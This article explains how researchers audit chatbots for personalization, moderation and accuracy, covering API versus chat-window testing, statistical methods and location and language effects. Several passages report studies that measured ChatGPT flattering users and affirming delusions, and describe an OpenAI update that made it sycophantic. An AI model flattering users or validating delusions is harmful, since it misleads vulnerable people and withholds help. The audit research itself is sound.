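The length of the answers is better evidence of a difference, since measuring it doesn't need a judge. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the web and 1,389 through the API. Gemini's were shorter on the web, averaging 1,746 characters compared with 2,333 through the API. The two routes produced different kinds of answers, but it is unclear whether the web versions withheld more.

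### Longer conversations

Kirgis and colleagues studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions, which may develop only over many messages. They used 14 opening messages, such as a sleepless user's claim that elevators were responding to his thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user who was open to strange ideas. Each opening led to four 20-turn conversations, one for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and route. For the chat window, research assistants copied every message by hand and used temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next.

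Two assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviors, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for protective ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 and added up the ratings for each reply. The scores below are averages of those totals.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviors | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
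| Protective behaviors | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

An API audit of GPT-4o would have made ChatGPT look much worse than it was. Suggestions to seek help scored 40 times higher in the chat window than through the API. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API than in the chat window, but with 14 conversations through each, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

OpenAI's routing may explain part of the GPT-4o result, though the study can't test this. If ChatGPT passed some of these disturbing conversations to GPT-5, the "GPT-4o" chat scores would fall between those of the two models, which they did.

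It also found that the timing of a test can matter more than the choice between the API and the chat window. An earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, had tested the same API models in August 2025 with the same opening messages. GPT-5 then showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as protective behavior. By early October protective behavior outweighed harmful behavior, although the API still listed the model under the same name. OpenAI describes this API model as the version of GPT-5 "currently used in ChatGPT", so it can change without getting a new name. An auditor who tested the API in August and the chat window in October could easily have mistaken the update for an effect of the chat window. The simultaneous requests of Wang and colleagues avoid this problem.

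In these studies, Claude Haiku was more sycophantic in the chat window than through the API, while GPT-4o was less harmful in the chat window. An auditor therefore cannot estimate what users see by adjusting an API result by a fixed amount.

### Levels of accuracy and differences between users

None of the three studies varied the user. They compared the overall level of accuracy, caution or flattery in the API and the chat window, whereas a sock-puppet audit compares one user with another. Even if the overall level in the API differs from that in the chat window, the difference between users can still be the same in both.

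Suppose a chatbot gives sound investment advice to 90% of 30-year-olds and 85% of 65-year-olds through the API, and to 86% and 81% in the chat window. An audit through the API would overstate the quality of the advice for both groups but correctly measure the five-point gap between them. Now suppose the company's hidden instructions in the chat window tell the model to be more cautious with older people, and the figures there are 86% and 70%. The gap in the chat window is then 16 points, and an audit through the API would miss most of it.

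To find out which case applies, an auditor has to test both users through both the API and the chat window. Doing so for every question would be slow, but an auditor running a large API audit could repeat a sample of the questions in the chat window. The sample should include questions on which the API showed no difference between users, because the auditor would otherwise miss an effect that exists only in the chat product.

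The API is the right place to test an app that another company has built on it. It is also adequate for claims about the model itself, as long as the auditor doesn't present them as claims about ChatGPT. The chat window also varies by account type and settings. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, which are sold to organizations, and switched off the memory and personal settings that many users leave on. Because of this variation, a separate study used 800 real users' own accounts to ask its questions.

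### Limits on testing the live product

Live testing is slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions in any three hours, and paused for two hours whenever they reached a company's own limit. Each system had to answer 7,290 questions in the chat window across all five runs, which takes six days of nonstop testing at 50 questions an hour.

Websites may also block automated browsers. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate their web tests, could not get their questions through, and copied everything by hand. Wang and colleagues' software ended a session when the site blocked it. These obstacles help explain why the two smaller studies have such weak controls. Repeating each of 100 statements five times for two products means copying 1,000 questions and saving 1,000 answers, and an overworked team is likely to cut twins first.

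A company can close an account that breaks its terms of service, which may forbid automated browsing. The loss matters little if the account is new, but it can ruin the comparison if the account has spent weeks building up a history.

### What the law permits

Sandvig and colleagues feared in 2014 that sock-puppet audits could be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and other researchers later sued the US government over the Act. Two of the plaintiffs, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious job seekers and job openings on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to see whether race or gender affected how the sites ranked candidates. The sites' terms prohibited false information and fake accounts.

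In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not, on its own, a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and are rarely read, so they give people poor warning that they might be committing a crime. He added that criminalizing violations would let each website decide what counts as a crime. Because this reading of the act settled the case, the court did not decide whether the Constitution protects audit research that breaks those terms.

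The ruling has important limits:

- It concerns criminal law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that breaking the terms could still have consequences under civil law, so a company might sue.
- It distinguishes written terms from barriers such as a password check. Getting past a barrier without permission can still be a crime.
- It leaves open what happens after a company sends a researcher a letter demanding that they stop.
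- It does not bind courts elsewhere in the country, as ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020), a law firm's note, points out.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court also read part of the act narrowly, but left open whether written terms can limit a person's access. A chatbot auditor who opens an account under an invented name is in much the same legal position as the researchers in the Sandvig case, but the position of an auditor who continues after a ban or a warning letter is much less certain.

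A "safe harbor" would address the risks that the ruling leaves in place. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research done under agreed rules. Such a promise would protect an auditor's long-running accounts, which a ruling on criminal law cannot do.

The European Union, by contrast, requires large services to give researchers data. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT now counts as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot designated under the act, and OpenAI has until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI's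 duties include assessing risks, paying for independent audits and giving access to data.

These duties fall short of what a sock-puppet auditor needs, because a right to request data does not include permission to run test accounts. The data may also differ from what users see, a problem that Wang and colleagues note in earlier audits of online platforms.

The designation may not cover the whole chatbot either. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, and call its 159.1 million search users "only a slice" of the picture. They expect many of the open questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise OpenAI. Wang and colleagues switched off ChatGPT's web search to reduce noise, so they may have tested a version outside the part of the product that the EU now regulates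 as a search engine.

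## How can an auditor tell a real difference from random variation?

A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so two users who ask the same question will nearly always see different text, even if the company knows nothing about either of them. Identical puppets on Google got nearly the same links, so an auditor could see most of the ordinary variation with a single control twin. One twin is not enough on a chatbot, so the auditor needs to collect many answers for each kind of user and compare how often each outcome occurs.

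### Why the same question gets different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling, in which software draws each next word at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If the model gives word i the score zᵢ, the word's probability is:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two words are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature (T) of 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and at T = 0 the software always picks the more likely word. Some APIs let the auditor set T to 0, but the chat window does not.

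Answers still vary at T = 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 words or word fragments, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

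The cause was rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1000 + 4 as 1000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. A chatbot's server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Other users' requests therefore change the scores very slightly, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small errors spread through the model's later calculations. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical.

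Errors this small matter only when two words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model favored "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" over "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Every later word then depends on a different beginning. The team also ran a small reasoning model on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, with random sampling switched off. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The team recommends many runs and error bars, which is also the only option for an outside auditor, who cannot choose the server.

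Companies also change the product during an audit, sometimes without announcing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, changed the system prompt late on April 27, and started restoring an earlier version the next day. An audit run that week could have tested three configurations, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

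Different accounts can also get different versions at the same moment. OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users before release, so two identical puppets may be using different models. Faults can affect only some users as well. In August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of the company's account, the share of misdirected requests rose from 0.8% to a peak of 16%. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. InfoQ (2025) reported that the problems, caused by three separate bugs, at first looked like normal variation.

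Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. Three changes each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic wrote that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. An outsider with a few accounts would have been even less likely to work out what had happened.

These sources of variation need different remedies:

| Source | What it affects | Remedy |
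|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Each answer separately | Collect many answers |
| Rounding on shared servers | Each answer, depending on traffic | Collect many answers, with all profiles asking at the same times |
| Model updates | Every answer after the update | Alternate between profiles throughout the audit |
| A/B tests and sticky routing | One account, possibly for weeks | Use many accounts and assign profiles to them at random |

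### Did the model change during the audit?

Alternating between profiles keeps an auditor from mistaking a product update for an effect of age, but the auditor still needs to know whether the results came from one version of the product or two.

Several methods can detect changes to a model from outside the company that offers it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one company. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the first word of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the companies they contacted said they could not discuss the details.

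Most endpoints do not reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for inputs for which two possible first words of the response are almost equally likely. At T = 0, the model sometimes answers such an input with one word and sometimes with the other, and even a tiny change to the model usually makes it return the same word every time. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred because the company Together AI had begun answering requests for one Mistral model with a different one.

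An unchanged model name doesn't prove that the system behind it is unchanged. OpenAI's API can return a "fingerprint", a code for the server configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*) sent the same prompt repeatedly for two months and saw between 37 and 223 different fingerprints for each of six model names. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to mark a fixed version.

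The answers may have changed fewer than 37 times, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers. One of the dated models, from August 2024, had 129 fingerprints in spring 2026, but earlier monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues found no change in its output between June and December 2025. The periods differ and the monitoring counted only large jumps, but the contrast suggests that many configuration changes have little effect on what users read.

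The chat window shows neither word probabilities nor fingerprints, so an auditor using it has to work from the text. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that does this. Each model wrote 2,000 fictional reviews, and the study tested whether the distributions of linguistic features in the text differed between models. A chatbot auditor could have one neutral account ask the same few questions every day and compare the linguistic features of the answers week by week. A sudden shift would be a reason to analyze the answers before and after it separately.

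### Why overlap scores miss real differences

Search auditors measure how much two result pages overlap and compare that with the overlap between the pages twin sock puppets receive. On a chatbot, this approach makes real differences look much smaller than they are.

Suppose the two profiles ask which funds to buy, and the chatbot sometimes refuses to name any. It refuses the 30-year-old with probability p₁ and the 65-year-old with probability p₂. Two answers disagree if one is a refusal and the other is not. For two answers to the 30-year-old, the chance of this is 2p₁(1 − p₁), and for two answers to the 65-year-old it is 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average disagreement within profiles is therefore:

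W = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²

If one answer comes from each profile, the chance of disagreement is:

B = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

Subtracting the first from the second gives:

B − W = p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)²

If the chatbot refuses the younger user 10% of the time and the older user 20% of the time, the disagreement between profiles is 0.26 and the average within them is 0.25. The older user meets twice as many refusals, but the score, which is the difference between those two figures, is only 0.01. If measurement error raised the score to 0.02, the implied gap in refusal rates would be 14 percentage points instead of 10. If error lowered the score to zero, there would seem to be no gap. The score also can't show which profile the chatbot refused more often.

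The formula also shows why overlap worked better for search. If a link always appears for one user and never for the other, the probabilities are 1 and 0, and squaring the gap between them does not shrink it. Search results are often close to this case, but chatbot answers usually are not, so squaring makes the gap smaller. Lists of recommendations have the same problem, because the expected number of items that appear on only one of two lists rises by the sum of each item's squared gap.

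Many search audits use a twin for only one of the profiles, which makes the problem worse because the result then depends on which profile has the twin. If only the 30-year-old has one, the noise floor is 0.18 and the disagreement between profiles, at 0.26, is clearly above it, so the chatbot appears to discriminate. If only the 65-year-old has one, the noise floor is 0.32 and the two profiles seem to differ less than the 65-year-old and its twin do, so the same chatbot doesn't appear to discriminate.

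Comparing the rates directly avoids these problems. The auditor calculates the refusal rate for each profile and subtracts one from the other to estimate the ten-point gap.

### How many answers are enough?

A standard formula gives the number of independent answers needed from each profile:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For refusal rates of 10% and 13%, the formula becomes:

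n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

About 200 answers per profile would be enough to distinguish rates of 10% and 20%. The gap is squared in this formula too, so smaller differences take many more answers to detect.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent. If an A/B test gives one account a more cautious model, all of that account's answers are more likely to be refusals. Statisticians measure this dependence with the within-account correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if accounts do not differ. At an average refusal rate of 10%, a correlation as small as 0.02 means the accounts' underlying rates have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so many accounts have rates near 6% or 14%.

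The number of answers has to rise by a factor called the design effect. If each account supplies m answers, then:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 answers per account and a correlation of 0.02 between answers from the same account, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, to about 5,300 answers per profile, from 53 accounts. At Wang and colleagues' limit of 50 questions an hour, collecting the 10,600 answers for both profiles would take almost nine days.

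Using more accounts and asking fewer questions from each would be more efficient. With ten answers per account and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is only 1.18, so about 2,100 answers from roughly 210 accounts per profile are enough. At that ρ, even an unlimited number of answers from one account provides no more information than 50 independent answers. An auditor with fewer than 36 accounts per profile therefore cannot reach the equivalent of 1,770 independent answers, however many questions each account asks. The value of ρ depends on the product, and a small pilot can provide a rough estimate.

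Answers also cluster by question, since some questions provoke far more refusals than others. If both profiles ask the same questions, the auditor can compare them question by question, and differences in difficulty cancel out. When Wang and colleagues compared test-retest agreement in the API and the chat window, they repeatedly drew random sets of questions and used the same set for both, to see how far the result depended on the choice of questions. Asking one question 1,770 times would give a precise result for that question but very little information about any other.

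### Turning text into something countable

The auditor has to decide what to count, and each choice has its own difficulties.

- **Recommended items.** The auditor lists the funds, products or sources in each answer and calculates how often each appears for each profile. Software has to recognize different names for the same item.
- **Refusals.** These include more than a flat "I can't help with that". Dai and colleagues also count answers that fulfill only part of a request. A search for stock phrases would miss an answer that politely changes the subject.
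- **Factual errors.** The auditor checks claims against an answer key. A longer answer contains more claims and so more opportunities for error, which means that errors per answer and errors per claim can point in opposite directions.
- **Tone.** Someone has to judge whether an answer is warm, condescending or cautious.

Auditors often use another language model as the judge because thousands of answers are too many for people to read. Model judges tend to give higher ratings to longer answers and to text that resembles their own, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect the verdict. The judges in *Dual Standards* differed widely in what they counted as moderation, so an audit's result can depend on which judge it uses.

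Even unbiased labeling mistakes make real differences harder to detect. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of refusals and wrongly labels 5% of other answers as refusals. If the true refusal rates are 10% and 13%, the measured rates will be 13.5% and about 16%. The three-point gap shrinks to 2.55 points because the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (0.90 − 0.05). To detect it, the auditor needs about 3,000 answers per profile instead of 1,770, before allowing for clustering. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct the measured rates, but the correction doesn't restore the lost precision.

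To learn the judge's error rates, an auditor needs people to label a random sample of answers from both profiles, including answers the judge passed. When Wang and colleagues checked their grading software, they included few answers it had marked right, so their check provides little evidence of how often it accepted wrong ones.

Auditors should hide the profiles from the judge, because a judge that sees them may make different mistakes for different users. Suppose the chatbot refuses both profiles 10% of the time, and the judge again recognizes 90% of refusals. It wrongly labels 5% of the other answers to the 30-year-old as refusals, but 9% of those to the 65-year-old, perhaps because it associates older people with cautious answers. The reported refusal rates will be 13.5% and 17.1%. The judge's errors account for the entire 3.6-point gap, and collecting more answers will only make the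 false result look more certain.

The auditor can easily hide the user's prompt from the judge, but answers can also reveal the profile, for instance by mentioning an approaching retirement. The auditor can remove such phrases before judging and count them separately, since they may themselves be a form of personalization. Shuffling the answers also helps, so that the judge does not see all of one profile's answers together.

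### A permutation test, step by step

Significance formulas make assumptions about how the data vary, and chatbot answers may not meet them. A permutation test mainly requires that the auditor assigned profiles to accounts at random. It works for any measure, including refusal rates and tone scores.

Suppose an auditor has eight accounts, gives four of them each profile, and asks 100 questions from every account.

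| Profile | Refusals in each account | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | 2, 6, 9, 15 | 8 |
| Age 65 | 7, 12, 16, 21 | 14 |

1. The auditor calculates the difference between the averages, which is 6 refusals per 100 answers.
2. The auditor assumes that age had no effect. The eight accounts would then have had the same refusals under any labels, and every way of giving four accounts the label "65" was equally likely. There are 70 ways.
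3. For each of the 70 arrangements, the auditor recalculates the difference.
4. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a difference of at least 6 in either direction. Here it is 14 out of 70, or 0.20.

A gap this large would therefore appear in one audit out of five even if age made no difference. If the auditor had instead shuffled the 800 individual answers, the p-value would have been about 0.01, and the result would have looked convincing. That shuffle is wrong because it treats answers from the same account as independent. The auditor assigned ages to accounts, so the test has to shuffle the age labels among whole accounts. If the accounts ran in simultaneous pairs, one of each age, the auditor should swap the labels only within pairs.

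An auditor can also use this method to tell when an audit is too small to find a significant difference. With three accounts per profile, there are only 20 ways to split the accounts between the two profiles. The real split and its mirror image always count toward the p-value, so it cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10.

With 50 accounts per profile, there are too many arrangements to list, so the computer draws a random sample of them. If B is the number of arrangements drawn and b is the number with a difference at least as large as the real one, a safe formula is:

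p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The p-value in a permutation test should be calculated as (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random rearrangements of the data, b is the number that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and the 1 counts the real arrangement. Chauvin and colleagues used a permutation test to compare word probabilities from two APIs, but their formula is b/B, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. No finite number of random draws can justify that result, which would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

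### Many outcomes in one audit

An auditor who tests 20 outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and there are no real differences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This stricter threshold can cause the auditor to miss real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below a chosen level, such as 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and gives the kth one a limit of 0.05 × k/m.

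| Rank | Outcome | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of answer | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Refusals | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Tone | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Factual errors | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Funds recommended | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The third row is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the auditor reports the first three outcomes. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit would be 0.01 for every row, and the auditor would report only the first outcome. Wang and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 63 comparisons, one for each combination of their seven systems and nine benchmarks. Without a correction, they could have expected about three false alarms.

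These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. Someone who looks at length, tone, refusals and a dozen other features, and then reports only the one that differed, has run many tests without correcting for them. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, the auditor publishes the profiles, questions, main outcome, judge's instructions, number of accounts and statistical test. The auditor should also state in advance what they will do if the company updates the model halfway through, and when data collection will stop, because adding answers until the result becomes significant also produces false alarms. An auditor who notices an unplanned difference while reading the answers can still report it as a lead and then test it on new answers.

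## Do chatbot answers depend on where the user is?

Chatbots' answers to local questions clearly depend on where the user is. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all estimate a user's location, and their makers say the chatbots use it to answer questions about nearby restaurants or the weather. It is much less clear whether location affects anything else, such as whether a chatbot will discuss a political topic. The largest audit of this found bigger differences between languages than between places, and most of its evidence about places could be explained by something other than location.

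### How a chatbot learns where a user is

When someone asks ChatGPT for good restaurants nearby, it may infer from their IP address that they are in San Francisco and send a search company the query "top restaurants San Francisco". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also take the city from a memory saved in an earlier conversation. Users can choose to share their device's location, but this setting is off by default.

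Gemini always collects some location data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the user's IP address and the home or work address in their Google account as the default sources. With permission, Gemini also uses the device's precise location, which it may receive from Google Maps even when the user has turned the setting off.

Claude may estimate a user's city or region from the IP address for features such as web search, according to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*. Users can switch this off, but Anthropic still infers their country to enforce its terms and decide which features to show them.

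| Route | Chat product | API |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Gives the company a general area | Belongs to whichever machine sends the request, often a developer's server |
| Localized web search | Uses the estimated location | Only if the developer adds a search tool |
| Address saved in the account | Used by Gemini | None, unless the developer supplies it |
| Device location | Used with permission | None, unless the developer supplies it |
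| Memory | May contain the user's city | None, unless the developer supplies it |
| Language of the question | Yes | Yes |
| Places mentioned in the chat | Yes | Yes |

A developer who adds the search tool in OpenAI's API can also set the user's city, region, country and time zone. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer described asking GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" Without the search tool, the model could not name a country. With the tool added but no location set, it answered that the user was probably in the United States, even when it did not search. OpenAI's system had added a sentence saying so to the model's instructions, and a reply on the forum called this expected behavior. If an auditor used the tool from 12 countries and left the location settings blank, the model might therefore have treated all 12 test users as being in the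 United States.

### Twelve countries and 13 languages

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of location and language. It is much larger than the same group's *Dual Standards*, which compared API and chat answers to sensitive prompts. The team collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 language models to 1,118 questions and statements likely to make a chatbot cautious. Many concerned one of 12 countries, such as statements about German politics. The team used machine translation to put the prompts into 13 languages in all, and native speakers checked the translations.

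To vary location, the team used VPNs to route its requests through other countries. This could affect the answers of only eight of the 15 models, because the team ran the other seven on its own computers.

Two language models and a custom classifier then judged whether each answer was moderated. "Hard" moderation meant a refusal or an empty response. "Soft" moderation meant an answer that was evasive, incomplete, false or buried in warnings. As in *Dual Standards*, the judges' results differed widely. The custom classifier found soft moderation in 54% of answers, and the two language models found it in 16% and 17%.

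| What varied | Lower rate of moderation | Higher rate of moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Religion, 13.3% | Miscellaneous dangerous or offensive content, 70.0% |
| Model | GPT-4.1, 20.6% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 38.4% |
| Language | Portuguese, 22.4% | Zulu, 33.8% |
| Location | Average of all places, 29.8% | Russia, 33.0% |

In their conference slides, Lipphardt and colleagues likewise described location as having a small effect, language a large one, and the query's content and the choice of model the largest.

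The paper's abstract gives a different impression, reporting relative differences of up to 60% "across locations" and citing soft moderation rates of 14.3% for German and 24.9% for Zulu. Those figures compare languages, averaged over all the locations. They also exclude outright refusals, which were more common for German prompts than for those in any other language. The gap between the two languages is smaller when refusals are included, with total moderation rates of 27.6% for German and 33.8% for Zulu.

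Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that models may be more cautious in Zulu because they have seen little of it in training. But a translation can make a statement sound harsher or milder, and the judges may also have been less accurate in Zulu. The team checked the judges' overall accuracy but did not report it for each language.

### Did location cause the differences?

Russia's high moderation rate may come from the mix of models available there. Only DeepSeek, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 answered requests from Russia, while all eight online models answered requests from Germany. Claude, the most restrictive model, supplied about a third of the answers in Russia but only an eighth of those in Germany. If Claude moderated 38% of answers everywhere and every other model moderated 28%, the rate would be 31.3% in Russia and 29.3% in Germany, even though no model treated the two countries differently.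 DeepSeek was the only model available in Cuba and Iran, the two places whose rates were not significantly lower than Russia's.

The team's best-known location result avoids this problem because it covers only one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics in just over 50% of answers to requests from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. India's rate was about 21 percentage points higher than Brazil's, a relative difference of 74%. A search auditor would want to know four things before attributing this difference to location.

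- **Did the requests go through the chat product?** No. The team used only the APIs and listed this as a limitation.
- **Did the team repeat each request?** No. It sent each one once, at the model's default settings, so random sampling affected every answer.
- **Was there a noise floor?** No. The team never compared two identical sets of requests from the same country.
- **Did all the places ask at the same time?** The team did not report matching the times, and the experiments took about three months, so an update to Gemini could explain the gap.

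The questions may have differed too. For each set of statements, such as those on German politics, the team used ten fixed statements and drew ten more at random. It designed the draws to cover all the statements evenly, so India and Brazil probably received different random statements. If Gemini treated the ten fixed statements alike in both places, the random ones would have to differ by 42 points to produce the whole gap.

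Lipphardt and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for the comparison between India and Brazil. That would be unusual in a single comparison, but with 44 sets of statements and eight online models, there are about 13,000 ways to compare two places on the same model and set. About one of them would reach that level by chance even if all the answers were independent, and they are not, since translations of the same statement tend to get similar treatment.

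Moderation of political statements was 38% above average in Germany and 34% above in Brazil, in relative terms. These results are harder to dismiss because all eight models were available in both countries and the figures cover many more statements than the Gemini example. A difference in dates could still explain them, as could failed connections if the judges counted empty responses as refusals.

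It is also unclear how location could have affected these answers. The team's system prompt did not mention a place, and API models do not search the web by default. The companies could see the VPN's address and used it to block some countries. To change the answers as well, a company would have to tell the model the country, apply a regional filter, or send requests from different countries to different versions of the model. All three are possible, but the help pages from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not describe any of them. The team ran one model, Qwen 2.5, on its own server, and telling it where the user was did not significantly change its moderation rate.

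The team published the chatbots' answers, so other researchers could run a better test by comparing locations for one model at a time, using only the ten fixed statements in each set. If Gemini moderated the same statements more often when queried from India in nearly all 13 languages, random sampling would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### Whose laws does the chatbot assume?

Place and language can affect more than moderation. Someone who asks about unemployment insurance needs the rules of the country where they work, but the language of the question can suggest the wrong country.

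In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", in English and Chinese. They ran each prompt under three system prompts, one of which told the model to give a single answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers without knowing which model had written them, and recorded which country's rules each one assumed. The table combines the results for all seven models.

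| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, answer assumes US rules | 24% | 1% |
| No system prompt, answer assumes China's rules | 4% | 51% |
| Told to give one answer, assumes US rules | 75% | 2% |
| Told to give one answer, assumes China's rules | 1% | 53% |

Most of the remaining answers compared several countries or described general principles. The models usually answered English prompts this way unless told to give one answer. They assumed China's rules in about half of their answers to Chinese prompts, whether or not they were told to give one answer.

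All seven models showed the same pattern, whether their developers were American or Chinese. Wang and Suresh caution that they did not isolate the effect of language, because a company could have added hidden instructions about location to requests sent through its API. Such instructions cannot explain the whole pattern, since three of the models ran on the researchers' own computers, where no company could add them.

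The wording of the prompts is a more serious confound. The Chinese version of "Administrative appeal and reconsideration procedures" uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a specific procedure in mainland Chinese law. The prompts were also in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Either might reasonably lead a model to infer that the question is about mainland China. Repeating the test in traditional characters, with Taiwanese legal terms, would show how much of the effect comes from the terminology and script.

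Like Lipphardt and colleagues, Wang and Suresh gave each model each prompt only once per language and system prompt. The lack of repetition matters less in Wang and Suresh's audit because the differences are much larger, appear in every model and come from low-randomness settings. But their audit did not vary the user's location. A Chinese speaker in Chicago might get better answers from ChatGPT than from the API if ChatGPT uses the Chicago IP address to choose which rules to apply.

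### Crossing location with language

To find out whether a chatbot's answers depend on the user's location, an auditor has to vary location and language separately in the chat product. Lipphardt and colleagues tested every language from every location, but they had no twins and used only APIs. A smaller audit could use two cities, two languages and a twin for every combination.

Suppose an auditor creates eight new ChatGPT accounts and randomly assigns four to Chicago and four to Berlin. In each city, two accounts ask in English and two in German. All eight ask the same 100 questions at the same time, starting a new chat for each question. The questions are about taxes, employment and benefits, and don't name a country. The auditor counts how often the answers assume German rules. The invented results below show each account separately.

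| | English questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2% and 4% | 58% and 62% |
| Berlin | 68% and 72% | 94% and 96% |

Each comparison identifies something different:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts with the same city and language | 2 to 4 points | Noise |
| Berlin and Chicago, both in English | 67 points | Effect of location on English speakers |
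| Berlin and Chicago, both in German | 35 points | Effect of location on German speakers |
| German and English, both in Chicago | 57 points | Effect of language in Chicago |
| German and English, both in Berlin | 25 points | Effect of language in Berlin |
| German in Berlin and English in Chicago | 92 points | Both effects combined |

An audit that compared only typical users in each country would find just the 92 points in the last row and miss the people the chatbot serves worst. In this example, German speakers in Chicago get German rules 60% of the time, and English speakers in Berlin fail to get them 30% of the time.

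The interaction is 95 − 70 − 60 + 3 = −32 points, so location and language together add 32 points less than the sum of their separate effects. Some of this gap is unavoidable because a share cannot exceed 100%, and adding 67 points for location and 57 for language to the initial 3% would give 127%.

Eight accounts are slightly too few for the permutation test. To test location, the auditor shuffles the city labels among the accounts that used the same language. There are six ways to do this for each language, or 36 in total, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. With three accounts in each combination of city and language, there are 400 arrangements and the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.005. An audit meant to detect small effects would need many more accounts.

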